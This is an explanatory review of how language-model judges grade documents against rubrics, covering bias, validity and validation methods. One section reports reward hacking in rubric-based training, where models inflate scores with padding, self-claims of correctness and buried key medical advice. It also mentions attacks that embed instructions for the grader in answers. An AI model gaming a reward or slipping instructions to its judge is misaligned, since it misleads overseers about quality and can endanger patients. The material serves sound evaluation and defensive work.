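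Judges err in both directions when they check citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, in which they had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as infinite, so the source was relevant but did not support the claim. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all.

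All eight judges were too strict on relevance. They accepted between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources, when they should have accepted 79.3%. The wording of the criteria may partly explain this. The relevance prompt also mentioned supporting information, so a judge could reasonably reject a source that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim.

On factual support, judges with similar F1 scores made very different mistakes. The counts below follow from the published rates.

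| Judge | F1 for supported claims | Supported claims wrongly rejected (of 115) | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 | 12 |

GPT-5.4-mini would be better for finding well-supported claims, and GPT-OSS-120B for keeping unsupported ones out of a report. Their F1 scores alone don't show this difference. The eight judges wrongly rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of supported claims. Leung and colleagues consider excessive strictness the main problem, because the judges caught at least about 86% of every type of altered claim. However, a single document with so many deliberate errors may not be typical.

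The remedy depends on whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Goel and colleagues found that small judges were too lenient, and that prompting them to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it made them stricter. Their verdicts also moved closer to Claude Sonnet 4's, though this doesn't show that they moved closer to people's. The same instruction would probably make an already strict judge worse.

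Averaging several judges does not solve the problem by itself. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a panel only combines its members' different thresholds, without showing which one is right. Human labels provide a reference for the right threshold, but calibrating a judge to them corrects its average severity better than its individual verdicts.

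### Too few or too many middle verdicts

Judges can also misuse the middle label. Gemini 3 Flash tended to avoid it in CHARM-100, while GPT-4o gave it too often at TREC. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied a related problem in fact-checking, where a judge could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence.

A panel of three judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7% of 150 claims that the dataset labelled "conflicting", and four individual judges did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. The prompt contained a detailed explanation of the "conflicting" label, three examples and an instruction not to choose one side instead. One claim labelled "conflicting" was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel chose "refuted"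 with an average confidence of 0.96.

Two of the judges seemed to detect the conflict but did not use the label. When Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence was mixed, they correctly answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Panels, confidence thresholds and splitting the decision into steps all left many errors. Splitting the decision also made judges label some one-sided evidence as conflicting, so part of the apparent improvement came from overusing the label.

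The result suggests a test for rubric judges, although "conflicting" does not mean the same as "partially satisfied" and no one had independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. The prompt could ask whether the report contains any of the required content and then whether any of it is missing. A program could turn the two answers into a verdict, returning "partially satisfied" if both are yes. Researchers should check this method against human grades, since it could produce too many middle verdicts by treating trivial omissions as missing content.

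Some judges choose a middle value even when the prompt does not offer one. Leung and colleagues asked for a score of 0 or 1, but in 29% of the 378 cases where the labelling models disagreed, at least one score was 0.5. The researchers counted 0.5 as a pass. A program that accepts only the permitted labels would reject a 0.5 and ask the judge again.

A simple check for either habit is to compare how often the judge and human graders use the middle label on the same documents. If people give it to 20% of criteria and the judge gives it to 5%, the definitions or the judge needs attention. Similar shares don't show that the judge is right, because it may use the label as often as people do but on different criteria.

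### The order of the labels

The order of the labels in the prompt can also affect the verdict on a single document. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score texts from 1 to 5 while they rotated the list of scores. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

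| Judge, grading news summaries | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order of options avoids it for every judge. If a prompt always lists "not satisfied" last, a judge like Gemma may seem strict partly because it favours the last option.

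Xu and colleagues also tested scales with two, three and nine labels. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five labels. On a measure from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), it ranged from 0.025 to 0.066 with three labels and from 0.035 to 0.172 with two. This slightly favours the three-tier scale.

Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Step-by-step checking reduced the bias by 8%, and two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. Describing the scores in prose instead of a list increased the bias by 21%.

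Averaging verdicts over different orders was more effective. Compared with using one order ten times, using ten balanced orders significantly improved correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

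Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* shuffles the labels once per call, which requires no extra calls. This stops the bias from consistently favouring the same label across a long rubric, but each verdict still depends partly on the label order in that call. A three-tier judge can instead grade the document three times, rotating the labels so that each appears first, second and last once. This triples the number of calls, so it makes most sense for mandatory criteria and for reports close to a pass mark.

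## Does a high score mean a good document, and how can that be checked?

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad document a high score. Suppose the hospital report meets all its criteria on costs, effectiveness and side effects, but recommends treatment A because of a trial that its publisher has since withdrawn. If no criterion covers the soundness of the trials, the report still scores 1, and a committee that trusts the score could buy the wrong treatment.

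A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. A high score can mislead because the judge misapplied the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people who use the same rubric detects only misapplication, since the people's verdicts also leave out whatever the rubric omits. Nagl counts agreement with human graders as evidence of validity but not as proof, because a poor rubric can make every grade wrong in the same way.

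### A failed exam with 90 points

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM judge with an official examining committee. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on a case. In 2025, three language models each wrote one under exam conditions. The committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

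| Judgment written by | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

A pass required at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three judgments fell short on both counts.

The committee and GPT-4o were closest on language, which was worth 10 points. GPT-4o gave each judgment 8, and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three judgments 0, while GPT-4o gave all three 28. The committee had found references to articles that do not exist and, in the judgment written by GPT-4.1, a legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst judgments were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee's.

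The committee and GPT-4o used the same criteria, so GPT-4o probably misapplied them. The criteria were broad headings such as "legal provisions used" and didn't specify how many points to deduct for an invented legal article. Nagl points out that nobody tested whether a rule defining fatal errors in advance would have helped.

Three texts and one outdated judge can't show how often this happens. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter, although its members denied this. Still, the case is a clear reason not to trust a judge just because its prompt contains the right answer.

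### Attorneys who preferred one text and scored another higher

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores put documents in the right order even when experts do the grading. The researchers took 30 tasks from commercial legal practice and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts set the level for six qualities at once, including depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one attorneys then judged the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared such answers in pairs.

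The table shows rank correlations, averaged over the tasks. With three levels, the correct order gives 1, the reverse order gives -1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5.

| Orders compared | By pairs | By rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys and the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.4 and the intended order | 0.421 | -0.250 |
| GPT-5.4 and the attorneys | 0.375 | 0.200 |

Comparing pairs recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while scoring with the rubric barely recovered it. Comparing pairs was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes per rubric score. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys more closely on pairs than on rubric scores, but not very closely on either.

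The correlations overstate how well individual attorneys compared pairs, because each task's order combines many judgments. Attorneys chose the intended answer in 66.9% of single comparisons, and rubric scores were higher for the intended answer in 54.2% of pairs. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is independent and right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Adding graders would not fix a rubric whose average scores put the levels in the wrong order.

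Individual criteria rarely distinguished between answers at different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that such answers earned on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower.

Criteria that describe faults caused a further problem in GPT-5.4's scores. On average, intermediate, good and excellent answers earned 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for merits, which is the right order. But the better answers also lost more points for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), leaving totals of about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the judge scored excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the attorneys' scores. A validation should therefore examine merits and faults separately.

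### How far does the result count against rubrics?

The most serious objection to the result is that the attorneys may have preferred the better answers because they were longer. In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one, so an attorney who always chose the longer answer would have picked the intended one almost every time. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer in 300 of the pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the attorneys judge their pairs again. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

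If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, attorneys would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time when length favours neither. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them, so bias may not explain the whole drop.

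Nagl raises two other objections. First, prompting raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real answers are often strong on some points and weak on others. Second, nobody had validated the 30 rubrics against graded answers, so the problem may lie in those rubrics rather than in rubrics generally. Yang and colleagues partly addressed the first objection by testing answers that mixed levels across the six qualities. GPT-5.4 still did better comparing pairs (58%) than using rubrics (45%), but no attorneys judged these answers.

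Newer judges show a much larger gap. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer in 89.0% of pairs but gave that answer the higher rubric score in only 46.5%. Because quality and length are linked, the 89.0% may partly reflect a preference for long answers.

Even if comparing documents in pairs is a better way to rank them, a writer needs a verdict on each criterion to know what to fix. A sensible compromise is to grade with the rubric and use expert comparisons to check whether better documents get higher scores.

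### Training a model to raise its score

The gap between score and quality widens when someone optimises for the score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting gaps in the rubric or the judge's mistakes.

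*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which were not used in training and test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

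The study attributes the drop to the weighted sum. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn similar points, but the reminder is much easier to add. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score on the physician criteria to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist raised it to 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42% barely raised it, to 27.1. None of these changes returned the score to its level before training, so the weighted sum is probably only part of the cause.

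*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. It compares the judge used in training with three stronger judges applying the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

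In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. "Partially satisfied" would fit these cases, but the judge could only answer yes or no. The study didn't test whether a judge given this third option would use it correctly.

A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. The three stronger judges compared a model's answers before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

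Both studies used model judges for scoring, so the size of the damage is less certain than it would be with human graders. Training on rubrics doesn't always do damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, models trained on writing tasks improved on the criteria kept out of training. Experts preferred research plans from Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model to the original model's plans 70% of the time, but found them more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons.

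Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and stopped training early. The training judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger judge's scores no longer showed the same improvement, so they used the model from step 100. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the answers every 20 steps. Growing disagreement between the two judges is a sign that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers.

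The total score can also rise while some parts of it fall systematically, as Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. Evaluators should therefore also track the scores for each category of criteria.

People can adapt to a rubric too. Nagl warns that students given rubric-based feedback may learn the rubric instead of the law. The same could happen to a report writer who revises several times against one set of criteria, so someone who isn't using the rubric should read the final version.

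### Checking the rubric and the judge separately

Validation can start with the rubric. Experts who have not seen it compare pairs of real documents on the same task and say which is more useful. The pairs should be similar in length, given what happened in *JudgmentBench*. Other people and the judge each grade the same documents with the rubric. The researcher then checks how often the preferred document scores higher.

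| Which scores match the experts' choices? | Where to look for the problem |
|---|---|
| Neither the human graders' nor the judge's | The criteria, their weights or the scoring formula |
| The human graders' but not the judge's | The judge or its prompt |
| Both | No problem found on documents of this kind |

Next, the judge's verdicts should be compared with people's on each criterion. At least two people should grade the same converted text, using the same definitions as the judge, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. Some criteria have more than one defensible verdict, and for these Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades. In one study that Nagl cites, judges performed up to 31% worse when they were selected for matching labels from people who had to choose a single grade.

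The researcher should make a separate three-by-three table of human and judge verdicts for each type of criterion. For the hospital report, one table could cover facts the report must state, another its reasoning and a third its faults. If the judge matches 80% of the human "partial" verdicts on facts but only 40% on reasoning, a combined table with equal numbers of those verdicts from each type would show 60%, which is not accurate for either type.

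The judge's agreement with each person should be compared with the two people's agreement with each other, using the same documents and measure. It is unfair to compare the judge with a majority vote but the people with one another, because a majority vote varies less than any one person's verdict.

Documents used to improve the prompt can't also serve as the final test. Each change might fix a few verdicts only because it suits the wording of those documents, and the judge would then look more accurate than it will be on new ones. Nagl recommends splitting the data by task if the judge will grade new tasks. If reports on treatments A and B appear in both halves, the test shows only that the judge can grade more reports on those two treatments.

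Zhang and colleagues, who compared output formats for judges, also measured how much verdicts depend on the decision rule. They graded the same answers with conservative, neutral and permissive instructions and counted the verdicts that stayed the same under all three. Criteria whose verdicts often change with the instructions probably need clearer boundaries between grades.

The comparison with people has to be repeated whenever the model changes, and it is safest to repeat it when the prompt or rubric changes too. The old human verdicts can be reused if the documents, the criteria and their definitions are all unchanged. A fixed test set gradually loses its value if people keep choosing prompts by their results on it, so it needs new documents from time to time.

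### How many partial verdicts are enough?

The middle verdict usually determines the size of the test because it is often the rarest. Suppose people mark some criteria "partially satisfied" and the judge agrees on half of them. The 95% error range around that 50% depends on the number of human partial verdicts:

```
half-width = 1.96 × square root of (0.5 × 0.5 / number of verdicts)
```

| Human partial verdicts | Error range |
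|---|---|
| 25 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

With 25 verdicts, the test cannot distinguish a judge that misses most partial cases from one that finds most of them. About 100 verdicts for each type of criterion is a reasonable minimum. Halving the error range from there would take 400.

The number of reports needed depends on how often people mark criteria "partially satisfied". Suppose each rubric has ten criteria of each of three types, and people give 20% of them that label. Each report then supplies two partial verdicts per type, so getting 100 per type would take 50 reports. If the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.1 and the test needs 55 reports. Each person would have to give 1,650 verdicts, not counting those on the separate documents for improving the prompt.

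Checking only the criteria that the judge marked "partially satisfied" could save time and would show how often those verdicts are right. It would not show how many partial cases the judge marked "not satisfied" or "fully satisfied". To estimate that number, people would also need to label a random sample of the criteria given those two verdicts.

For serious errors, the concern is usually how many the judge misses. A judge that catches all 60 fatal errors in a test could still miss about 5% of such errors in other reports. A hospital that can't accept that risk should have a person check those criteria in every report.

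### Test documents with known outcomes

Human labels show how the judge performs on ordinary documents. Artificial documents are much cheaper and can reveal faults that ordinary ones rarely expose. Nagl recommends setting the permitted change in score in advance and testing both the judge and the rubric on artificial documents before any real grading. A set for the hospital rubric might look like this.

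| Test document | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An empty report | A score near zero |
| A good report on another illness | A score near zero |
| A copy of the committee's request | A score near zero |
| A complete report checked by an expert | A high score |
| The complete report with repetition and filler | No higher score |
| The complete report reworded | The same verdicts |
| The complete report without its cost comparison | A lower verdict on costs only |
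| The complete report with an invented reference | No higher score |
| The complete report with "this report meets every requirement" | No higher score |
| The complete report with instructions to the judge | The same verdicts |
| A sound report that reaches another defensible recommendation | Credit for its reasoning |

The statement that the report meets every requirement is based on a problem found in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where trained models added claims of correctness to their answers. Scores fell when the researchers regraded those answers with instructions not to reward such claims. Hidden instructions are a more serious threat. Nagl cites a study in which 56.9% of attacks that embedded instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders.

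Removing the cost comparison from the report tests the rubric as well as the judge. If the verdict on costs changes from fully satisfied to not satisfied, the judge has worked correctly. But if the total drops only from 0.95 to 0.92 and a report without costs is useless to the committee, the criterion needs a higher weight or a gate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its reward before training by editing answers to 300 medical cases in similar ways and measuring the change in the rubric score. Rewording an answer changed the score by about 1 point, so smaller changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

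| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the most important advice | -0.9 |

An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher than before. As these results suggest, the later training produced long answers that omitted or buried the key decision. The same check is worthwhile for a rubric that will never be used to train a model, since a human writer could make the same edits.

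As in the tests for length and halo effects, the judge should grade the unedited report more than once. Passing all the tests shows only that the judge resists the problems they cover, so the set of tests should grow as people find new problems.

### Seven safeguards for a rubric judge

Nagl's design for grading law exams, published in October 2026, combines most of these checks. By the review's definition, a judge is trustworthy when seven safeguards reduce its known weaknesses enough for the intended use.

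| Safeguard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A task-specific rubric | The examiner writes or reviews narrow criteria that give credit for arguments and for other defensible solutions |
| Checked evidence | The judge quotes a passage for every credit, and a program confirms that the passage exists |
| Test answers | The judge and rubric pass a set of answers with known outcomes before real grading |
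| Repeated runs | A sample of answers shows how much scores vary with the run, the judge and the version of the rubric |
| Comparison with people | Independent human grades provide the standard, with separate data for tuning and testing |
| Control by the examiner | The judge proposes a grade and flags doubtful cases, and the examiner reads every answer and decides |
| Records and data protection | The system logs how it reached each grade and every human change, and protects candidates' personal data |

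The rubric has to be final before grading starts. If the examiner finds a mistake in it halfway through, they give the corrected rubric a new version number and regrade all the earlier answers on the changed criteria. Otherwise two candidates could receive different marks for the same answer.

The logs should include the judge's original proposal, the final decision and the reason for any change. Over time, these records can show whether examiners are correcting how the judge applied a criterion, changing the rubric or making an exception for one candidate. They can also show whether an examiner accepts every proposal.

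Each safeguard has some support from law or research, but nobody has tested them all together. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic legal grader on alternative solutions, even though German courts will overturn a decision that marks a defensible answer as wrong. It is also unknown whether examiners notice a confident but wrong proposal. Nagl builds rubric judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review in favour of such judges.

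### Which uses does the review support?

The case for using language models as graders is strongest for feedback on practice work, because rubrics and individual feedback help students learn, and a wrong verdict does less harm when no mark depends on it. No one has yet tested whether feedback written by a model improves learning in law. Generous grades can mislead students about how ready they are, so Nagl recommends telling them how uncertain the feedback is.

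The review also supports using a judge to compare AI systems in benchmarks, provided experts wrote the rubrics and the researchers validated the judge against legal experts. Errors on individual answers matter less in benchmarks because the results are averages over many answers, but a judge that favours one system's style can still distort the ranking.

Using the judge as a second reader in real exams is plausible but barely tested. The examiner would mark every answer and recheck those where the judge's total was very different. When researchers reviewed the largest differences on US law exams, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model.

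The review does not support letting a model mark exams without an examiner, and it found no study that validates this for exams that count. German law requires examiners to read and evaluate each answer personally. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. An examiner who simply adopts the model's grade may not satisfy the EU law, which requires meaningful human involvement.
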